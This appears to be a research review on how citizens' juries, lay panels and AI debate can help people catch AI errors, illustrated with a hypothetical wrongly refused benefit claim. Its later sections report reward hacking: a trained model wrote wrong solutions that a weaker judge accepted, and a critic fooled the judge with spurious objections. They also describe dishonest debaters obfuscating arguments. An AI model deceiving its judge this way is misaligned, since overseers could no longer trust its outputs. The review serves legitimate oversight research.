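The organisers wrote the question so that accuracy conflicted with explanation, and they set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple, explainable system is sometimes just as accurate as a complex one. Counting insured weeks is probably such a case, so an authority that cited these votes to justify an unexplained benefits system would be relying on a trade-off it probably doesn't face.

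Jurors can also base a preference on a mistaken belief about how people behave. One Coventry juror worried that doctors would wrongly follow a machine that is almost always right, especially if it gave no explanation. In most of the experiments on individual readers described earlier, however, explanations tended to make people accept wrong answers more often. Much of that research did not yet exist when the jury met in early 2019, so witnesses could have told the jury about only some of it.

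### Juries in Australia and Brussels

Citizens' juries on AI elsewhere have been less interested in explanations than in who supervises the systems. In 2023, 30 Australians spent 18 days, mostly online, considering when health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes how the jurors learned about cognitive biases and how to ask critical questions, watched videos by four experts and sent in questions. After ten days they listed what they still didn't know, and the researchers found material to fill the gaps. The jurors then met for three days in Sydney and wrote their recommendations in their own words.

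A recommendation needed 24 votes to pass. The jury adopted fifteen recommendations, all but two unanimously. The first was for a national charter for AI in health care with independent governance. Others were for continuing evaluation, training data that represents the whole population, and training for clinicians. The jury did not want to ban medical AI and said that all Australians should have access to it. One of the two disagreements was over making diverse datasets compulsory. A single juror objected that specialised datasets might serve minority groups better.

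Carter and colleagues list two earlier British bodies that reached similar conclusions, a 29-person jury on automated decisions in 2018 and a 50-person council on biometric technology in 2020. Both asked for independent monitoring, clear responsibility and a way for people to refuse.

In Brussels, about 20 residents considered an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. They listed the households that should have priority and the values and conditions the system should respect. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who were involved in the project, are unusually critical of it in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026). They found that the process gave people without expertise a hearing and helped them make sense of the issue together, but also limited the problems they could raise and discouraged other ways of thinking about the issue. The scenario assumed that software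 would allocate the electricity, so the jury mainly discussed how it should do so.

### Legitimacy and the choice of witnesses

None of these juries had to find a mistake in an AI's output. Pop Stefanija and Heyman explain that a question suits a citizens' jury when it involves conflicting values and has no clear right answer. The votes and recommendations show what people wanted from AI once they had learned about it, but not whether they would have noticed the missing sick pay.

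The main argument for citizens' juries is that people who have to live under a policy should have a say in it. The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued that those who exercise power owe an explanation of it to the public as well as to the individuals it affects. If he is right, the benefits authority should tell the claimant why it refused her claim, so that she can correct the record. It should also tell the public how it uses the system and who answers for its mistakes, so that they can judge whether it should have this power at all. Few citizens have time to study such an explanation, but a citizens' jury gives some of them the time and lets them question the people responsible.

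Trial juries have a similar justification. Ellsworth notes that American courts value a representative jury both for democratic reasons and for the range of experience it brings. But democratic authority doesn't make a decision correct. A jury could approve the benefits system after a fair and thorough process, and the system could still wrongly refuse the woman's claim.

How well a citizens' jury represents the public also depends on who responds to the invitation. The Australian organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households, but only 109 eligible people responded. The final jury resembled the population in characteristics such as age and education, though Carter and colleagues accept that its members were probably more civic-minded than most Australians.

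A more serious objection is that the organisers can steer the result, because they write the question and choose the witnesses. In a trial, each side calls its own experts and has a strong motive to fill the gaps the other leaves. A citizens' jury depends on its organisers to do this. In Australia, the four expert speakers and the lead facilitator all co-authored the study. The speakers reviewed drafts of one another's videos, but people who had worked together on the project might have overlooked the same things. In Brussels, a hired organisation recruited and briefed the witnesses, and the researchers helped to choose them and to set the question.

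The British juries had better safeguards, with witnesses who argued for opposite sides and an outside panel that checked the materials, but no rejected job applicant spoke. The jurors could have asked for one, as the Australians asked for more information, but people don't always realise whom they haven't heard from. An organiser could test how much witnesses matter by giving two juries the same question and different witnesses. Coventry and Manchester heard the same witnesses, so their disagreement over recruitment must have had some other cause.

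## Do groups catch an AI adviser's mistakes better than individuals?

Two experiments gave the same AI advice to groups and to people working alone. Groups followed the AI's mistakes more often than individuals did in one experiment and less often in the other. Several other studies provide indirect evidence, because they tested only groups or because the AI gave no advice.

### Predicting who will reoffend

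*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the larger of the two studies. American online workers read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, earlier offences and the current charge, and came with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm that several US states have used. Participants saw the prediction only as "will reoffend" or "will not reoffend", with no explanation.

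Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned how often they and COMPAS had been right. COMPAS was right about five of the eight, and the average participant did about as well. Then 93 people judged six more defendants alone, while 233 others judged six more in 92 groups, chatting online until every member chose the same answer. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 40 cents.

| | Individuals | Groups |
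|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| d′ | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in correct decisions was well within chance. Measured by d′, groups were no better or worse than individuals at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but they were more likely to accept both.

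Whether groups gain accuracy by accepting more of an adviser's predictions depends on how often the adviser is right. COMPAS was right on only 57% of the defendants in the main task, so the extra mistakes groups accepted nearly cancelled out the extra correct predictions. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, and people accepted its correct and mistaken predictions at the same rates as they did with COMPAS, groups would make 72% of decisions correctly and individuals 61%, but groups would still miss more of the adviser's mistakes.

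Groups did have two advantages. When they correctly overruled COMPAS, their members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Individuals generally lost confidence when they went against the algorithm, but group members didn't. Groups' accuracy also varied less by defendants' race. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while groups were only about two points less accurate.

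### The machine as tiebreaker

The chat logs suggest why groups accepted more. Many groups began by saying whether they agreed with the prediction, a natural place to start because a "risk analysis bot" opened every chat by repeating it. Some members used the algorithm to end an argument ("Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine"), and others cited it to support a view they already held.

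Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the advice when their members hold weak, conflicting opinions and reject it when one member objects strongly. In one group, the first speaker thought the case "could go either way" and noted that the machine predicted reoffending. Another member disagreed and persuaded the others, arguing that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was committed as a juvenile.

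Tiebreaking could explain most of the result. The researchers had planned groups of three, but people dropped out or went idle, and 43 of the 92 groups ended up as pairs, in which every disagreement is a tie. If members had judged cases exactly as individuals did, trios had followed their majority, and divided pairs had accepted the AI's prediction, the groups would have rejected 35% of wrong predictions and 23% of right ones. They actually rejected 32% and 24%. The close match may be partly luck, since the calculation assumes that members erred independently and that talking changed nobody's mind. But the groups could have become more accepting of the AI's predictions without any pressure to conform.

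The benefits authority should therefore decide in advance what happens when its panel can't agree. The claimant still has a chance if a deadlock sends her file to an official, but if members have to keep talking until they agree, accepting the system's recommendation is the obvious way to end the discussion.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Of the 93 individuals, 22 had been assigned to groups but worked alone because the researchers couldn't form a group for them, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The task was also very hard. In a pilot without AI advice, people were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so few participants had much basis for catching a mistake.

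### Logic puzzles with a scripted assistant

The second direct comparison used problems with definite answers. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave Master's students 19 logic puzzles and a scripted assistant that looked like a chatbot. The assistant offered an answer and a rationale for each puzzle. Six of its answers were wrong, but the first nine were all right so that participants would come to trust it.

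Twenty-two students worked alone with the assistant, and the rest worked in six teams of four. (The paper's averages and test statistics fit seven teams better than six.) Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. The solo students then saw the assistant's answer and made a final choice. "AI-first" teams saw its answer and talked for two minutes. "Group-first" teams talked for one minute, agreed on an answer, then had another minute to reconsider it with the assistant's advice.

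The solo students finished with 69% correct, almost the same as the assistant's 68%. Group-first teams reached 75% and AI-first teams 79%, though neither beat the assistant by a statistically significant margin.

Natali and colleagues counted people as misled when they gave up a right answer for the assistant's wrong one. This happened significantly less often in teams than among solo students, and less often in group-first teams than in AI-first teams. But group-first teams more often kept a wrong answer when the assistant had the right one, and so finished slightly behind the AI-first teams. Talking first seems to have made them more suspicious of good advice as well as bad.

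If the group-first teams had combined their members' private answers, weighted by confidence, they would have made 38 errors in total. They made 32 after discussion and 19 after seeing the assistant's answers. In these teams, the assistant therefore removed about twice as many errors as discussion did, although Natali and colleagues conclude that deliberation with peers appears to be the most powerful booster of performance. One minute of discussion may have been too short to show its full effect.

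The sample is far too small to settle the question. Seven teams would have seen only 42 wrong answers in total, and the measure counts only cases where the team had started with the right answer. By comparison, the groups in the reoffending study saw about 240 wrong predictions. An experiment needs about 390 judgements of wrong outputs on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, even if the judgements are all independent.

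The two kinds of team are also hard to compare because their starting answers were defined differently. The starting answer for group-first teams was the one they had agreed on after talking, while for AI-first teams it was a weighted average of private answers. The assistant may have misled group-first teams less often partly because they had already committed to an answer together.

### Pairs with exact or uncertain information

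Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, varied the task but kept the way people worked together the same. They put 256 people into pairs and asked each pair to plan three trips by choosing the most efficient of ten routes for each. Each person first wrote down a choice alone. The partners then discussed their choices in a chat, received the AI's recommendation, and settled on a joint answer. The AI was wrong on one trip in three.

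Some pairs had exact information about things like traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities. Separately, some had to consider four constraints and others eight.

| Version of the task | Correct alone, before advice | Correct as a pair, after advice | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact information | 87% | 91% | 65% |
| Uncertain information | 45% | 51% | 43% |
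| Four constraints | 76% | 79% | 56% |
| Eight constraints | 55% | 62% | 51% |

The paper doesn't report overreliance separately, but these averages limit how high it could be, because a pair that accepts wrong advice gets the answer wrong. Pairs with exact information must have rejected at least 89% of the wrong recommendations and accepted at least 92% of the right ones, which is excellent oversight. Pairs with uncertain information accepted at most 38% of the wrong recommendations, but they also rejected at least 35% of the right ones. They would have scored 67% if they had accepted every recommendation.

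The pairs who were unsure trusted the AI too little, whereas the groups in the reoffending study trusted it too much. The number of options may partly explain the difference. Someone who guesses at random will agree with the AI half the time when there are two possible answers, but only a tenth of the time when there are ten.

The experiment can't show whether pairs did better than individuals would have, because nobody worked alone with the AI's advice. The gains of three to seven points between the first and last answers could have come from the discussion, the advice or both.

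### Teams whose members know different things

In those experiments, every member had the same file. On a real panel, one member may know something the others don't, as with the woman who remembers that sick pay counts, but groups often fail to use such knowledge.

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI helps with this problem. Students in 81 teams acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided the facts among team members so that most would start out preferring a worse candidate.

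Twenty-five teams of three worked without AI. Another 28 teams of three could consult "Alex", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had all the facts. In the last 28 teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's share of the facts, so it recommended a wrong candidate. Participants knew that Alex had relevant information but not how much.

Teams without AI chose the best candidate 28% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Teams with the fully informed Alex did so 68% of the time, and teams with the partly informed Alex 29%.

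Many teams resisted the bad advice. Among the teams whose discussions the researchers could analyse, 79% followed Alex's recommendation when Alex was fully informed, but only 41% did when Alex was partly informed. These teams were much more discerning than the groups in the reoffending study, which accepted 76% of right predictions and 68% of wrong ones.

However, rejecting the wrong candidate didn't lead teams to the right one. Only eight of the 28 teams with the partly informed Alex chose the best candidate, and in all eight at least one person had preferred that candidate before the discussion. The others mostly fell back on their own first preferences. Zercher and colleagues think members distrusted Alex because nobody could confirm the facts that only it had. Those facts were true and, combined with what the members knew, would have pointed to the best candidate. The teams discussed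 them at length but made little use of them.

A benefits panel has an easier job in one way, since it only has to reject the wrong refusal, not find the best of four options. But nobody else in the room can confirm the woman's memory of the sick-pay rule, so members could distrust it, just as the students distrusted Alex's facts.

An AI can also help such groups without recommending anything. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three did a similar hiring task online. A language model that summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate raised the share of groups agreeing on the right candidate from 33% to 57%. Because the model made no recommendations, the study doesn't show whether groups would catch wrong ones.

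### Recognising machine-written text

In another set of experiments, participants read a three-paragraph news article and try to work out which paragraph a language model wrote, so the AI isn't advising them. This is somewhat like checking an explanation, because readers have to notice that a fluent passage isn't quite coherent. But knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a paragraph doesn't establish whether it is true.

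*Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?* (Uchendu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people could identify paragraphs in articles that were written by GPT-2, an early model from 2019. Online workers without special training were right 45.0% of the time when working alone, compared with 33% for guessing. A second set of workers, who could see the first set's answers, were right 51.4% of the time, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .054). Writing professionals improved more, from 56.1% alone to 68.9% after discussing the articles by video in groups of three.

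The professionals talked to each other, while the untrained workers only saw other people's answers, so the professionals' greater benefit from working together may come from discussion rather than expertise. When the professionals were right, they cited breaches of common sense as a reason about twice as often in groups as alone (28% compared with 13%). One member can point to such a flaw, and the others can see it for themselves.

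Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, ran a follow-up study with 49 freelancers, who judged 14 articles alone and then discussed the same articles by chat in groups of two or three, without having to agree. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 54.8% in groups without a chatbot and from 48.9% to 57.4% in groups with a chatbot that asked probing questions, so the chatbot made no clear difference. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the articles a second time.

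### Why the results conflict

The two direct comparisons differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting reoffending | Logic puzzles |
| Could a member prove the answer? | No | Usually |
| Reasons given with the advice | No | Yes |
| Private answer before the advice | No | Yes |
| Joint answer required | Yes | Yes |
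| Group size | Two or three | Four |
| Setting | Anonymous online chat | In person |
| Groups followed wrong advice | More than individuals | Less than individuals |

The most plausible cause is demonstrability, which is high for logic puzzles and low for predictions about reoffending. The trip-planning experiment supports this, because pairs with exact information caught most of the AI's errors, and a partner in those pairs could work out the best route and explain it. However, people with exact information were already right 87% of the time before any discussion, so they may have caught the errors simply because they knew the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that demonstrability helps groups more than it helps individuals.

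Both experiments required a joint answer, so forced consensus can't be the whole explanation. It probably does the most harm when nobody can prove which answer is right, because members then have no better way to end a disagreement than to defer to the AI. Yet the trip-planning pairs with uncertain information also had to agree, and they followed the AI less than half the time. This may be because they had ten options, or because they had already made and discussed their own choices.

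Members of a panel may or may not answer privately before seeing the AI's advice, and the group may or may not talk before seeing it. Natali and colleagues varied only whether the group talked first. Even their AI-first teams had already answered privately, unlike anyone in the main part of the reoffending study. The private answers might therefore have protected the teams. If so, a panel could get most of the benefit by having members write down a verdict before they open the system's recommendation.

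Most research on individuals suggests that giving reasons for an AI's advice should make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, richer forms of AI advice made people follow it more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong. But reasons may work differently in a group, because they give a doubtful member something specific to challenge in front of the others. The groups in the reoffending study saw only a prediction, such as "will reoffend", with no reasoning to challenge. The puzzle-solvers could check the assistant's rationale line by line, but they never did the same puzzles without it, so the study can't show whether the rationale helped.

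### Comparisons still to make

None of these experiments varied both whether people saw an explanation and whether they worked in a group. That would take at least four conditions, with individuals and panels each seeing the same outputs with and without reasons. Neither direct comparison set discussion against a simple vote among people who had all seen the AI's advice, so they can't show whether a group that resists a mistake does so because its members talked or because there were more of them. Nor did any experiment keep the advice the same while requiring some groups to agree and letting others record a split.

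The AI advisers were also weak by current standards. They were a risk score that was barely better than chance on the cases used, a script, a route planner that was wrong a third of the time, and GPT-3.5. Current models make fewer mistakes on problems like these, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder for a lay group to refute. The encouraging result from the logic puzzles comes from cases where the team had the right answer before it saw the assistant's advice. A group may not have a right answer to defend against a persuasive error if none of its members know the subject.

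The most useful experiment for the benefits authority would give individuals and panels the same mix of sound and unsound refusals, each with the system's reasons. Half of each would also get the payroll record and the rules. If panels outperformed individuals only when they had these documents, the authority would know to spend money on better files before recruiting more people to read them.

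## Does hearing two AIs argue help a lay judge?

The groups in those experiments had only one AI adviser, so anyone who doubted it had to find the flaw without help. In *debate*, a second AI looks for the flaw. The two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a *judge* (a person or another model) decides which answer is right.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. Only one AI can win, and training rewards winning. In the original proposal the AIs choose their own answers and may agree, but most later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other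 a wrong one.

The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater trained to win will learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the premise holds in a given setting.

Suppose one AI defends the refusal of the benefit claim and another argues for granting it. The first says the claimant has only 24 insured weeks. The second replies that this leaves out three weeks of sick pay. The first falsely replies that sick pay doesn't count as insured work, and the second quotes the clause that counts it. The judge began with a file and a rulebook, but now only has to read that clause and add three weeks to the 24.

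The exchange is short because the debaters follow only the point on which they disagree. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so the opponent picks that half and the first debater splits it again. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 such steps lead to a single number that the judge can check. For the 52 weeks in the claimant's year, six steps would be enough.

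The paper also has a mathematical version. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with the first debater on question q after statement x and reply y. The first debater can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that some statement x convinces the judge whatever the reply. Longer debates add more alternating steps. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only fairly quick computations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which is believed to be far larger than the class such a judge could settle by checking a single argument. But perfect debaters have unlimited computing power, and real ones don't.

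### Early experiments with human judges

The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, in which people argued about tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore limited each round to one disputed claim and added a form of cross-examination that made it harder for debaters to reinterpret their earlier statements.

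Two studies from 2022 tested short written debates about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers to a question about it. Some workers also saw passages that a writer had chosen to support each answer, and some saw the writers' arguments as well. The passages made workers more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further.

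One possible reason was that neither argument responded to the other. The second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the passages were right 75% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

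The first clear gains came when judges couldn't read the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time, although the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

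Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer and the judge asks questions before deciding. The consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges who heard from a human consultant were right 74% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. The benefits panel is also in that position.

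An opponent helped mainly by bringing out evidence that a dishonest consultant would have withheld. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. More skilled debaters could reduce the mistakes caused by unused evidence, but more skilled consultants would probably cause more mistakes by keeping key evidence from the judge.

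Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was so bad at defending wrong answers that judges did better with a dishonest consultant than with an honest one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo. They generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds did no better than judges who only read the finished transcript, so a panel could probably read a debate instead of taking part in it.

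The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues set aside every debate verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and judges had answered 94% of those correctly. A benefits authority could similarly send low-confidence cases to an official.

However, a model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of similar questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Judges who accepted an honest model's answer would therefore have done slightly better than judges who heard a debate. Debate is for cases where nobody can be sure the model's answer is honest and correct.

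### Why it matters that the text was hidden

The judges in the two successful studies started with only a question and two answers, so almost any genuine quotation gave them useful information. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the story themselves, and the selected passages helped them but the arguments did not. Part of the later studies' success probably came from debaters finding the relevant part of a long text, rather than from their arguing with each other.

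Experiments with AI judges have had similar results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on every kind of task when that answer was assigned at random. But debate consistently improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. The results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore tests debate with judges who lack expertise in the subject.

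Hidden text is a reasonable model for some real cases. If the claimant's file were 400 pages long, seven lay people would not read all of it, and two AIs competing to quote the most relevant pages could help them a lot. If the file is only a payroll record and a page of rules, the panel can read it directly and will probably gain less from the debate.

Either way, the quotations have to be genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a tool to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. A debate over the benefit claim would need software that checks every quotation against the payroll record and the rules. The software still couldn't reveal sick pay that the employer had never recorded.

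The experiments also guaranteed that someone argued for the right answer. Two copies of the system that overlooked the sick pay might both recommend refusal if they could choose their answers. The authority could require one copy to argue for granting the claim, which would at least give that copy a reason to search the record for more weeks.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with prior beliefs

People often already have an opinion about the question before them, as they wouldn't about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe what they wanted to hear. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks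 block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The AIs cited reference sources in both procedures, and each procedure had 448 sessions.

| Judges' prior views | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
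| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Among mainstream judges, it led consultancy by 15.2 points, but about half of that lead arose because consultancy lowered accuracy. When the consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge was still right afterwards only 39.5% of the time. Among sceptical judges, debate's lead was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

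Judges were still poor at knowing when they were right. After debate, their confidence had a Brier score (the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50%". After consultancy the score was 0.335, worse than always saying "50%". If an authority weighted votes by confidence after a consultancy, it could give extra weight to mistakes.

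The comparison with consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with an incorrect one. If judges treated a better consultant in the same way, their average accuracy with one that was right 90% of the time would be

0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37 ≈ 79%

which is higher than the 70% they reached with debate. Consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. But judges would still catch only 37% of its errors. With debate they would catch about 70%, provided their accuracy didn't depend on which answer the system would have recommended.

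For an authority with an accurate system, debate would therefore lower average accuracy but protect more people like the benefit claimant. The authority could keep some of the accuracy and gain some of the protection by holding debates only on cases where a mistake would do serious harm. Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic form of consultancy, in which the model defended the answer it had chosen, but they did not compare it with a full debate.

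### One critic may be enough

A full debate takes a long time to read, and recent work with AI judges suggests that much of it may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and argued for it, and another instance of the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. The weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the answer was right. Neither debater had to argue against its own assessment of the answer.

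Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed roughly the same. So the critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference.

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objection as one more opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a lay panel could easily treat an objection the same way. If the critic says that three weeks are missing, the panel should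 check the payroll record rather than discuss which AI seems more trustworthy.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to these judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found something similar when it compared debate with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with two consultants and 56.7% with one. Most of debate's gain over a single consultant came from hearing the other side.

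Human judges may need the rebuttals more. In a quarter of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues' judges made in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's claims. Nobody seems to have tested whether a lay judge who reads an answer and one good critique does as well as one who reads a full debate. This would be useful for the benefits panel to know, because a single critique might add only a minute to each case.

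### Debate as a way to train models

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI models. A model rewarded by a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of doing the task, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether debate stops a model from learning to fool its judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge's ability to spot wrong answers stayed about the same throughout training, and the model's accuracy held up.

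At its peak, the model trained with debate got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy didn't fall afterwards. That matters more than the gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Debate worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated flaws properly. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The judge in all this work was a model, so the results can't show how quickly a debater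 would learn to exploit lay people.

### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can also win by making an argument so long or tangled that nobody can find the flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Debate update*. They found it when people debated physics questions, and it seemed possible to build such an argument for every question they had studied.

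Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. An honest debater can use a standard test to prove that it has smaller factors. A dishonest one picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different, but their physics arguments were much harder to tell apart.

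Suppose the benefits system supports its claim that an employer's letter is forged with 1,000 small steps, one of which is wrong. If the opposing AI knows there is a flaw but not where it is, it can only say that some step must be wrong. A dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument. A judge who checked 20 steps at random would have a 2% chance of finding the bad one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first published in 2025. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

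In the older form of debate, a dishonest debater benefited when nobody could find the flaw in its argument. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can assign low probabilities to a suspicious set of claims without knowing which one is false, and the prover loses if it can't show where those probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average defeat a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has.

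The protocol protects against false arguments, but it also rejects some true ones. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent steps all to be correct. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is only 37% likely. Few people could tell whether a given step was 99% or 99.9% likely to be right. An argument is much more stable if it rests on many independent pieces of evidence and would survive the loss of a few.

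For the benefits authority, rejecting an unstable argument could simply mean that an official looks at the file, which is a tolerable drawback. But nobody knows how many real arguments are stable enough, and the paper reports no experiment with people. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability incorrectly.

### Judges swayed by style

The premise that lies are harder to defend depends on judges responding mainly to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 lay judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side's answer was true or false.

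Persuasive skill may favor the truth in a debate. When Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Making consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. But the judges in those tests were models, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. Skilled debaters with less evidence to quote might rely more on style.

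Another reply is that style wasn't the main problem in earlier debates. Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric for only 8% of their judges' mistakes in human debates, while in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. But most of those judges were experienced debaters, and lay people may be easier to sway.

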